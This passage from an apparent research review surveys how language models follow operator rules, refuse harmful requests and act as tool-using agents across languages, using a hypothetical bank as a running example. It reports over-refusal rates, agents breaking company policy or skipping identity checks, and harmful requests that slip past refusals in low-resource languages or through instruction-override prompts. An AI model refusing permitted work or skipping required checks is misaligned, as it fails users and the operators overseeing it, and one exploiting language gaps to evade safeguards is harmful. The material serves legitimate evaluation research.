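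That result doesn't hold for models in general, so it is less alarming for the bank. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, answered in English 89.1% of the time when told to, and instructions scored 90.2 on it against 83.1 for steering. The comparison also favoured steering, because the researchers tuned its settings on the benchmark and tried only simple instructions. Even on Llama, instructions scored higher than steering in six languages, including Swahili (83.8 to 49.8). *CLaS-Bench* suggests that models ignore language instructions particularly in lower-resource languages, but Llama wrote in Swahili 95.8% of the time when asked to, and in French only 51.3%.

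Both models are small, and the instruction was in the user's message. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which operators don't have for most models they reach through a company's API.

### A language rule over nine turns

In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) used an English system prompt for conversations in Spanish. The prompt told a model to tutor a Spanish learner at beginner, intermediate or advanced level, to limit its grammar and vocabulary to that level, and to "keep everything in Spanish". The same model played the student under a separate prompt. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters produced 360 dialogues of nine turns each.

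The tutors' replies differed by level as intended. On a Spanish readability scale where higher means easier, beginner replies averaged 92 to 101, depending on the model, and advanced replies were 12 to 17 points lower. But the differences between levels shrank during the dialogues, mostly because replies at every level became harder and longer.

The researchers call this alignment drift. The result doesn't show that an English prompt loses its effect faster in Spanish conversations, because they ran no English lessons or Spanish prompts for comparison. The simulated student may also have contributed to the drift, since its prompt didn't give it a level and the tutor may have adapted to increasingly advanced Spanish from the student.

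Gemma and Llama also broke the language rule by adding English translations in brackets, mainly for beginners, and Qwen sometimes switched to Mandarin in the middle of a reply. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan regenerated any reply in which their software found English or Mandarin, so they measured drift in difficulty, not in language. If those replies had stayed in the conversation, later turns might have contained more English or Mandarin, because earlier replies influence later ones.

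### Wording the rule so that a test can check it

Answering in the wrong language does more harm when the user can't read the reply. Qwen's use of Mandarin and Gemma's use of English in brackets both break the rule "keep everything in Spanish", but only the Mandarin is likely to be unreadable to a learner. An answer in English also doesn't help a customer who speaks only Yoruba. But a customer who has written four messages in German can probably read a German reply, even if her last question was in English.

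*OLA* separates two errors that a test can easily confuse: disobeying a stated language and misjudging an unstated one. "Reply in the customer's language" falls between them, because it could refer to the latest message, to most of the conversation, or to the language the customer knows best. The bank could remove most of the ambiguity with a longer rule:

> Reply in the language of the customer's latest message. Ignore pasted text when deciding. If the message is too short to tell, keep the language of your last reply. If the customer asks for a particular language, use it until they ask for another. Leave product names in English.

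Each sentence settles a case that the short rule leaves open:

| Test case | Acceptable under the short rule | Acceptable under the longer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four messages in Hindi, then a question in English | Hindi or English | English |
| A Yoruba question about a pasted English loan agreement | Yoruba, arguably English | Yoruba |
| A conversation in Hindi, then "OK" | Hindi or English | Hindi |
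| An English message that asks for a reply in Hindi | Hindi or English | Hindi |
| Any of these, answered in Chinese | No | No |

Messages that mix languages would still be a problem, but only 1.6 to 3.2% of the students' messages in Curaçao and Aruba did. The rule also covers only the reply, so an operator who doesn't want an agent to work in English between replies has to add a separate instruction.

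A model might reasonably treat "Always reply in English" as a default that a customer can change by asking for Hindi. If the bank that wrote the rule wants no exceptions, it should add "even if the customer writes in another language or asks for one". It could also allow one fixed sentence in the customer's language explaining that the service is only in English, and ignore that sentence when scoring whether the model followed the rule.

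The scoring also has to match the rule. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid language confusion, reports one set of results that ignores stray English and another that counts any English as an error. The stricter scoring would fail a good Hindi reply for including a savings product's English name, while the more lenient scoring would miss an English paragraph in the middle of a Hindi reply. The bank could list the English terms it allows and count all other English as an error.

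The bank should run each conversation with and without the rule, as Kim and colleagues did, and include cases where the rule requires something the model wouldn't do by default. GPT-5 already answers in the language of the latest message, so a more informative rule for it would be "keep to the language in which the conversation began".

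## Safety evaluations across languages

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with money laundering, whatever the system prompt contains. Safety evaluations across languages test whether a model that refuses such a request in English also refuses it in other languages. They cover more low-resource languages than the tests of system prompt rules do. As with the bank's ban on investment advice, the model must recognise what the user is asking for and decline, but here the refusal comes from training rather than an operator's rule.

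The first results came out in 2023. Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests from an English test set into other languages, and models answered requests that they refused in English. Using a test called MultiJail, Deng and colleagues found that unsafe replies were more common in languages with fewer resources. A third group built XSafety, which covers 14 safety issues in ten languages. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first multilingual safety benchmark. Safety research still concentrates on English, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026).

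### Refusals by resource level

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) has the clearest recent figures on how refusal rates vary with the amount of text available in a language. It tested three small open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, and seven with 0.1% to 1%, including Hindi, as medium-resource. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

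| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 51.0 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 | 44.0 |

In the medium-resource languages the average was 78.9%, so most of the loss occurs between languages like Hindi and languages like Yoruba. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies as refusals or non-refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 600. When it was wrong, it more often labeled a non-refusal as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

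*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports a similar drop in refusal rates, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in its four target languages.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a much smaller gap between English and other languages for Llama 3.1 8B than Aziz and colleagues did. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests, or 9.3%. The rate was lowest in Tagalog (6.7%) and highest in Swahili and Bengali (10.7%). In Aziz and colleagues' test, the same model failed to refuse about two thirds of the harmful requests in low-resource languages.

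The two studies count different things, which probably explains much of the contrast. If a model answers a harmful Swahili request with a muddled paragraph about something else, Aziz and colleagues would count the reply as a failure to refuse, while the other study would probably count it as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests models in African languages, warns that poor writing can look like a decision not to help, so a safety score that ignores the quality of the language may be too favourable. The bank would have the same difficulty in Yoruba, because an incoherent answer about shares would contain no investment advice but would not help the customer.

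The 9.3% also depends on Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that labelled the replies safe or unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on other material, it did no better than guessing, flagging about 45% of the unsafe texts and about 45% of the safe ones. It can't have been guessing on the English replies, since it flagged none of them, but it may have missed unsafe replies in any of the languages. The English sample is also small, at 75 replies. A model that gave unsafe replies to 4% of requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving none in a sample that size.

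### Tests by governments and developers

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two larger open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts per language, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators rated a reply as acceptable if it was safe and relevant.

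On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not publish which model was which. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English, so resource level alone does not explain the differences. On privacy, English did about 8% worse than the best other language for one model and about 14% worse for the other.

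Both models did worst on attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable replies only about half the time. The testers put the system instructions and the user's text into a single message, without the markers that normally separate them, so these results may not show how well the models would follow an operator's rules.

The joint test also exposed problems that affect any measurement of refusals. The annotators disagreed with the automatic judge on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the judge had accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Models also refused less directly in some languages. In Cantonese, they sometimes described a legal alternative without explicitly declining, and a judge that looks for "I can't help with that" could miss such a refusal.

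Some prompts were harmless in the place where the annotators judged them. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and one of its prompts was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright has expired in Canada, so Vij and colleagues treat the prompt as invalid there. Local institutes can catch such errors, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that the institutes had unequal roles. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

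Developers report tests of stronger models in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. On clearly harmful requests, results were similar in all seven languages, and English had the lowest rate of harmless replies. These results are very different from those for small models in Yoruba.

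Anthropic writes that recent models do almost perfectly on these requests, so a gap between languages would be hard to detect. It built a harder set of 140,000 harmful and harmless prompts, but only in English. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, combines the seven languages into one figure, which could hide a weakness in Hindi. Anthropic reports that 96.34% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless when it had no system prompt.

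For strong models in widely used languages, the gap is probably now small on straightforward requests. I don't think anyone can say yet how far it has narrowed in low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* presents its 9.3% as what remains after two years of multilingual safety training following tests of GPT-4 in late 2023. But Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than a year after those tests, and it is a different company's model. To measure a change, researchers would have to give current models the 2023 requests in the same languages and judge the replies in the same way.

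### Rules taken from local regulations

For most of these tests, researchers defined harm in English and then translated the requests. Zhao and colleagues instead built BabelSafe from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI in 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and the researchers used those rules to generate permitted and forbidden requests in the same language, without translation. Five models then labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

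BabelSafe tests checker models, which read a text and decide whether it breaks a policy. It does not test whether chat models refuse requests, but it is relevant here because its rules are specific, like the bank's. Many checkers look for a fixed list of general harms, and they missed most violations when requests were worded subtly. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the plainly worded violations and 4% of the subtler ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, which received the relevant rule with each request, caught 94% and 72%.

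This suggests that a model's general sense of harm is a poor substitute for reading the rule, although the two models differ in other ways too. A bank that never states its ban on investment advice can't expect safety training to enforce it, in Arabic or in English.

BabelSafe can't be used to measure a performance gap between languages, because it tests each language with its own rules and requests. Its 13 language settings, two of which are varieties of French, include no low-resource language.

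### Why refusals fail in some languages

The usual explanation is that most safety training data are in English, so models learn to refuse in English but do so inconsistently in other languages. This fits the overall fall in refusals from high-resource to low-resource languages well, but it fits the detailed results less well.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compared the available data in six categories and found that gaps clearly followed a language's resource level in only two. In one category the pattern was reversed. The gaps also depend on which datasets a research community has had reason and means to build. Swahili, for example, has data on misinformation because an election made the subject urgent. A language's overall shortage of data may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a particular kind of request in that language.

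A shortage of data also leaves open whether the model fails to recognise a Yoruba request as harmful or recognises the harm and answers anyway. Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these apart by examining activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one and scaled the result to length one. This gave a "harmfulness direction", *v*. The harmfulness score of a request is *s* = *h* · *v*, where *h* is the activation at its last token. A higher score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones.

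The researchers calculated *v* from the ten high-resource languages and applied it to all 23. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore held usable information about harm even in languages where they rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse. When the researchers raised the scores artificially, many refusals returned, and the low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

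In low-resource languages, a model's harmfulness signal can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones but be too low to trigger a refusal. To correct for this, Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on high-resource languages, set its cut-off with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, and used it to raise or lower the signal. In low-resource languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

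Their title overstates the results. The models still failed to refuse some requests after the researchers strengthened the signal, and the researchers conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Weak understanding may still explain others. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found that a refusal signal derived from English carried over to 13 other languages, but Yoruba behaved differently. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that one low-resource language can't show whether the problem is general. The six low-resource languages in the newer study suggest that it isn't confined to Yoruba, at least in small models.

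### From trained refusals to an operator's rule

A model that refuses harmful requests 44 percentage points less often in low-resource languages will not necessarily break the bank's rule against investment advice far more often in Yoruba. The model learns to refuse requests about money laundering from many training examples, whereas the bank's rule is in the prompt, in the same English words for every customer.

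Misreading requests would also cause failures with system prompt rules. A model that doesn't understand a Yoruba message can't recognise a request for help with fraud or for advice on which fund to buy. But if Aziz and colleagues are right, models recognise harmful requests more often than their refusal rates suggest. The harmful requests they tested were probably also easier to recognise than many requests for investment advice. For example, "What do people my age usually do with their savings?" is an innocent question at most companies but a borderline one at the bank.

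No developer has trained a cut-off for this particular bank's rule, so the problem of a badly placed cut-off would not carry over directly, but something similar could happen. Models also learn to obey system prompts from examples, as in the training that Wallace and colleagues proposed. If those examples are mostly in English, models may check requests against the prompt less reliably in Yoruba. Moon and colleagues' results show no sign of this in Hindi. Rules written in English held slightly better when users contradicted them in Hindi than when they did so in English. Nobody has published equivalent results for Yoruba.

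Operator rules have a further disadvantage unrelated to language, which is that they can conflict with a model's training. Training inclines a model to refuse help with money laundering but to answer ordinary questions about savings, so a bank's rule against answering those questions has to overcome that inclination. The rule could therefore fail more often than a trained refusal in every language and still have a smaller gap between languages.

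Tests of Claude Opus 5 provide some evidence that safety instructions in a system prompt can make replies safer than training alone does in several languages. Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt and then with the one it uses on Claude.ai, which contains safety instructions. Across seven languages combined, the share of harmless replies to harmful requests rose from 96.34% to 98.54%. The system prompt may not be the only cause, because the model always reasoned before replying in the tests with the prompt, but did so in only some of the tests without it. Much of the rise could also have come from English alone.

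The bank could learn more by running its own test. It would ask the model the same investment questions in English and Yoruba, with and without the ban in the system prompt, and have Yoruba speakers read the replies. It would also give the model a standard set of harmful requests in both languages. If refusals of those requests fell by 40 percentage points in Yoruba but compliance with the ban fell by only 5, the bank would know that published refusal rates are a poor guide to how well the model follows its rule.

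### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also break the bank's instructions by refusing too much. If a customer asks in Hindi how criminals copy bank cards, so that she can protect hers, the bank wants the assistant to help. An assistant that refuses fails at the job in its system prompt, even though it violates no safety policy.

Anthropic publishes refusal rates by language for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These are percentages, and lower is better:

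| Model | English | Russian | French | Mandarin | Korean | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests on sensitive topics almost three times as often in Hindi as in English, but the difference is only 0.7 percentage points. For every 10,000 such requests in each language, it would refuse about 106 in Hindi and 37 in English. A bank would probably see fewer refusals, because most of its customers' questions are less sensitive. Anthropic found no matching difference for harmful requests and suggests that the model is slightly more cautious about harmless ones in some languages.

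Low refusal rates on this test don't guarantee low rates on harder requests. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the English requests here but 8.50% in Anthropic's more difficult English set, where harmless questions came with long justifications. The model might also refuse a Hindi-speaking customer who explains at length why she is asking, but there is no Hindi version of that set to measure how often this happens.

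In low-resource languages such as Yoruba, the small models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests and answered more than half of the harmful ones. The refusal figure is probably too high, because their judge tended to label other responses as refusals.

Safety instructions in a system prompt can also increase over-refusal. Across the seven languages combined, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.47% of harmless requests on Claude.ai, compared with 0.09% without a system prompt. The bank's ban on investment advice could similarly lead a model to refuse permitted requests, for example to explain the interest rate on a savings account. A test of the ban should therefore include permitted questions that resemble forbidden ones, in every language the bank serves, and count refusals to answer them as failures.

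## Tool-using agents given the same task in different languages

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search of customer records or a function that freezes a card, and decides what to do next after each result. If the bank's assistant becomes an agent, its system prompt will need rules about actions: check the customer's identity before changing an account, get explicit consent before moving money, and pass any disputed payment over £500 to a member of staff. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which deals with company rules of this kind, notes that a failure can be purely procedural even when the customer and the agent are both honest, as when an agent issues a refund before checking the customer's identity.

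A test that checks only the final answer misses rules the agent broke along the way. Suppose two customers report stolen cards, one in English and one in Yoruba, and the agent tells both that a new card is on its way, but it ran the required identity check before ordering the card only in the English conversation. Both answers look equally good, so the broken rule shows up only in the record of tool calls.

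### Comparing the steps

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared these records instead of the answers. They gave eight models the same tasks in different languages, 41 in all, for 2.38 million runs. The tasks came from five public test sets with matching items in every language, and from a set of 100 longer planning problems written for the study. Each model could use five simulated tools (Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish). The model wrote a tool's name and input, and a program recorded the call without carrying it out.

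A Hindi run might produce the record "Translate, Search, Finish", and the English run "Search, Finish". The similarity score is twice the number of matching steps divided by the total number of steps in both records. These two records score 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, and identical records score 1.

A model that receives the same Hindi task twice may take different steps each time, so a low similarity score between Hindi and English runs doesn't by itself show an effect of language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran each task twice in each language. Within-language agreement is the average similarity of two runs in the same language, and between-language agreement is the average similarity of runs in two different languages. Policy retention is between-language agreement divided by within-language agreement. ("Policy" here means a model's way of choosing actions, not an operator's written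 rules.) Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.9005 within languages and 0.6424 between them, so its retention is about 71%.

| Model | Within-language agreement | Between-language agreement | Policy retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.906 | 0.675 | 72.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 0.863 | 0.618 | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.679 | 0.490 | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.901 | 0.642 | 70.9% |

The last column differs slightly from the ratio of the two agreement columns because it pools all pairs of runs, while the agreement columns give each of the six test sets equal weight.

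These four models, the larger ones that kept to the required format, ran with sampling switched off, so they always took the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. With moderate sampling, retention was higher, at 79% to 92%, because it is between-language agreement divided by within-language agreement, and within-language agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.70. Between-language agreement stayed at about 0.60.

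The study gives several reasons not to treat the 71–73% range as a general rule. With only five tools and short records, even runs on unrelated tasks look alike. Their average similarity was about 0.56, so Llama's 0.64 between languages is not far above chance. Correcting for this lowers retention roughly fivefold, to about 15%. Retention also varied with task length, moving by 6 to 7 points when the researchers told two models to take fewer or more steps. That is more than twice the spread between the four models in the table. At least two of the three smaller models they added fell outside the range.

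The main difficulty for an operator is that an agent can take different steps without breaking a rule. An extra Translate step in Hindi lowers the similarity score but does no harm. But if the bank's agent takes ten steps in English and skips only the identity check in Yoruba, the two records still get a near-perfect score of 2 × 9 / (10 + 9) = 0.95. Similarity doesn't reliably predict correct answers either. Among the models that kept to the format, accuracy usually rose with similarity, but in a quarter of the combinations of model and test set, accuracy fell as similarity rose.

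### The detour through English

In all five public test sets, every model that kept to the format used the Translate tool more than any other. Among the four larger models, the share of non-English runs that began with Translate ranged from 43% for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, to 84% for Qwen3 235B. The models' written reasoning was about 99% basic Latin characters, even when the task was in the script used for Hindi. The models evidently translated the task into English, planned in English and then answered.

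Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether this detour affects the later steps by removing the Translate tool. This shortened the records, which raised agreement between languages in all four models because shorter records score higher. Adjusted for length, agreement fell by 3 to 4 points in Gemma. For Llama and Qwen3, one version of the adjustment showed a rise and the other a fall. The researchers accept a result only when both versions agree, so for these two models the claim rests on the four of six test sets where they did. Sarvam-M, which translates least, showed no fall.

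They also required models to translate into English first, and predicted that this would help more in models that didn't already translate. It raised agreement in Sarvam-M, Gemma and Llama and slightly lowered it in Qwen3. Most language pairs in the study don't include English, so a Hindi run and a Tamil run have more in common once both have been translated. This suggests that translating first makes an agent's behaviour more uniform across languages, at least in some models.

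When the prompt told models to write their reasoning in the language of the task, Gemma did so in 0.79% of the runs in non-Latin scripts and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. Someone reading only the final answers would not have noticed the failure. The researchers tested this instruction on just these two models, and other models can reason in other languages with a different method. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" at the start of the model's reasoning, so that the model continues in that language. As with Llama and "Respond in English" in *CLaS-Bench*, a model's failure to follow an instruction doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

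Something similar seems to happen inside models that have no translation tool. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined which words a model's intermediate layers come closest to producing while it processes French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For the words that carry most of the meaning, the layers first came close to the English word and only later to the word in the target language. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews several studies that found the same pattern. But *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites work on models trained on both Japanese and English whose internal activity leans towards Japanese, so the internal language probably depends on the training data. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), internal processing resembled the English version more closely for high-resource languages than for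 others.

If a model converts a Hindi request into something close to English before it plans, the request and the bank's English rule are then in the same form. That would help explain why translating the rule makes so little difference in widely used languages. The model would also be more likely to make conversion errors in languages it reads badly, and tests in English would never expose them. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) gives an example in Igbo, a Nigerian language, in which the query only implies what it is asking about. Stating this explicitly before the agent plans directs the agent to the right source of data.

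But if conversion were complete, a contradiction in Hindi would be as persuasive as one in English, and Moon and colleagues found it less persuasive. Conversion also can't explain failures that occur when the model converts back to write its answer, such as in under 80 words of Yoruba. And these studies of internal activity examined how models process language and didn't test whether they obey an operator, so the connection to rule-following is an inference.

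### Customer-service agents

Several research groups have translated tau-bench, an English test that is much closer to the bank's situation. One model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent has to use tools to solve the customer's problem while following a written company policy, and a program mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state.

*SEATauBench* includes the setup most operators use, in which the policy, tools and database are in English and only the conversation is in another language. The success rate in this setup averaged 61% across three agents and five languages, compared with 62% when everything was in English. When the policy, tools and database were also translated, the average fell to 51%, with a low of 45% in Thai and a high of 58% in Mandarin.

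Some of that further fall may come from faults in the translated test. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) applied the same translation method to Japanese. A judge model attributed failures in about 16% of the retail conversations to the test itself, mostly because the tools had Japanese descriptions but still expected English inputs. The figure was 1 to 2% in the researchers' own version, which they localised and corrected by hand. *SEATauBench* uses software to convert inputs back to English, so it may have fewer such faults, but retail also has the lowest scores of its three businesses after full translation.

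The average of 61% hides larger losses. In Thai conversations under the English policy, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 69% to 59% for the airline and from 71% to 61% for the telephone company. An agent can also reach the right final state after breaking the policy on the way. To catch this, the researchers had a judge model label GPT-5-mini's errors. An error counted as critical if it caused the task to fail or violated an important policy or security requirement, even in a successful task. These figures, calculated from the published counts, are for conversations under the English policy:

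| Language of the conversation | Airline: conversations with a critical error | Retail: conversations with a critical error | Airline: critical policy violations per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54% | 48% | 67 |
| Mandarin | 60% | 47% | 57 |
| Indonesian | 59% | 52% | 59 |
| Vietnamese | 62% | 51% | 77 |
| Filipino | 63% | 59% | 73 |
| Thai | 70% | 76% | 75 |

(One conversation can contain several violations. The table leaves out the telephone company because its published results repeat the same figures for different languages. The paper's overall rate of critical errors in English, 38.27%, is also lower than its own counts imply, which is 44%.)

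The agent did worst in Thai, making critical errors in three quarters of the retail conversations. If the judge reads Thai less well than English, that could explain part of this figure. In the other languages, the increases over English were mostly modest, and the agent violated the airline's policy less often in Mandarin and Indonesian than in English. The simulated customers also made critical errors, in 30% of the Filipino retail conversations and 20% of the English ones, and some of these errors made the agent's task harder.

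The first row is at least as worrying for the bank, because a model that makes a critical error in about half of its English conversations isn't ready to change accounts in any language.

Stronger models do better, and their language gaps are less regular. Yano and colleagues compared success on tasks that are the same in the English and Japanese versions, with the policy in the language of the conversation:

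| Model | Airline, English | Airline, Japanese | Retail, English | Retail, Japanese | Telecom, English | Telecom, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 90.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 93.5 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.1 | 77.2 | 86.3 | 76.7 | 92.7 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.9 | 52.8 | 72.1 | 35.4 | 80.1 | 50.0 |

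GPT-5.6 Sol lost 10 points in the airline tasks and gained in the other two businesses. There were only 41 airline tasks, each run three times, so its loss amounts to about four tasks. The small Qwen model lost 30 points or more in all three businesses. An operator who picks a small model based on its English scores would greatly overestimate how well it performs in Japanese.

Agents can fail at identity checks, often the first step in a company's policy, when callers speak another language. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with English policies on 4,500 simulated telephone calls. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it fell by 8.4 points in Mandarin and 14.7 in Korean. Much of the drop came from failed caller lookups. An exact lookup succeeded in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin ones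 and 26–56% of Korean ones, depending on the system. Korean and Chinese callers gave the family name first, and agents often entered it as the given name. An agent trying to follow the rule may therefore turn away a genuine customer. The Korean results were better in text, where two systems completed 82% of the same tasks on average, compared with 41% for the voice systems.

### Other agent tests

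Agent tests that cover more languages provide less evidence on whether agents follow company rules. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on 699 tasks in 23 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. All five succeeded less often in the low-resource group of languages than in the high-resource group. In a sample of failures, mistakes in using tools and managing the sequence of steps made up a larger share of errors in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. On one set of tasks, low-resource conversations also used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as English ones with a similar number of turns. Operators usually pay by the token, so serving a Khmer speaker could cost considerably more even when the agent behaves identically.

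In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on tasks such as managing email and calendars in simulated phone apps. The gap between English and the average of ten other languages was 8.8 to 18.4 points. These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which is generous because a customer usually gets one attempt. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 9.1 points with three attempts and 14.0 with one.

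The researchers also examined the actions of three of the agents. Outside English, all three used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. For GPT-5.4, the share of calls that changed something fell from 30.5% to 28.1%. Most of the additional failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or from unsatisfactory text, and hardly any came from wrong quantities or categories. The bank would care about a wrong number of actions, because making a transfer twice is a serious error even if both amounts are right.

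Using Claude's results, Caciolai and colleagues estimate that the model caused 55% of the gap, faulty translation 35% and the checking system 10%. In one task, the English user asked for calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages after passing all three in English. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, reworked translated tasks to remove such faults and raised agents' success by up to 32.7% over minimally translated versions. In the best case, agents came within 3.1% of their English performance, but large gaps remained elsewhere. Their tasks are now part of *MAPS* (2025), a set of 805 tasks in 12 languages that also tests whether agents resist attacks. *MAPS* translates the users' requests but leaves the tools and their surroundings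 in English, much as an operator would.

### When a program can't read the agent's steps

The checking programs in instruction benchmarks sometimes miscount words or sentences. Agent tests add another source of error because a program must first find the tool calls in the model's output. Mukherjee and colleagues searched for them with a single text pattern: the word "Action:" followed by a tool's name and its input in brackets. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B often wrote sentences such as "We will use Translate." instead. The program found no tool calls in 76.4% of the model's runs and scored its accuracy at under 2%, which misleadingly suggested that the model had failed across languages.

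In the same runs, GPT-OSS got the two highest raw scores for consistency between languages, because two empty records count as identical. When the researchers added two worked examples of the required format to the prompt, the model's measured accuracy rose twenty-sixfold. Its accuracy on the outputs that the program could read barely changed, so the gain came from the program being able to read more of them. The researchers left GPT-OSS out of their main comparison and recommend against ranking any model when more than about a fifth of its outputs can't be read by the program.

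The original tau-bench had the opposite fault. It treated empty replies as technical problems, retried them, and dropped the conversation from the results if the reply stayed empty. Qwen3.5 4B, a very small model that often returned nothing, therefore scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks, but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted the dropped conversations as failures. Their own Japanese test also had a formatting problem. An instruction to produce output in JSON, carried over from tau-bench, led Kimi K3 to send customers JSON instead of sentences, more often in Japanese than in English. Kimi K3 scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese on the shared retail tasks, but the formatting problem makes this gap weak evidence of how well it understands Japanese customers.

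But some missing tool calls are real failures. In Mukherjee and colleagues' long planning tasks, Qwen3 235B produced no tool call in about a fifth of its runs. These failures were concentrated in low-resource Indian languages, and the same tasks failed in both runs. If the bank's logs show no identity check in a Yoruba conversation, someone has to read the raw output to learn whether the agent skipped the check or the logging program missed it.

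## Separate models that check conversations against a written policy

If nobody at the bank can read Yoruba, a checker model could mark whether each Yoruba conversation complies with a written policy. The bank could run the checker on every reply before the customer sees it, or on the day's stored conversations. The policy could be the same English sentence used in the assistant's system prompt, "never give investment advice".

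The checker's task is easier than the assistant's. If a rule written in English forbids recommending a fund, the checker only has to detect that a Yoruba reply recommends one. The assistant has to understand a Yoruba question, answer in Yoruba, and keep following the rule when the customer pushes. Tests of checkers can therefore show whether a model can apply an English rule to text in another language, separately from whether it would follow the rule itself.

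Many checkers detect only a fixed list of harms and can't apply a policy supplied by the operator. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, check conversations against the policy they are given, though Zhao and colleagues note that these models are often much larger.

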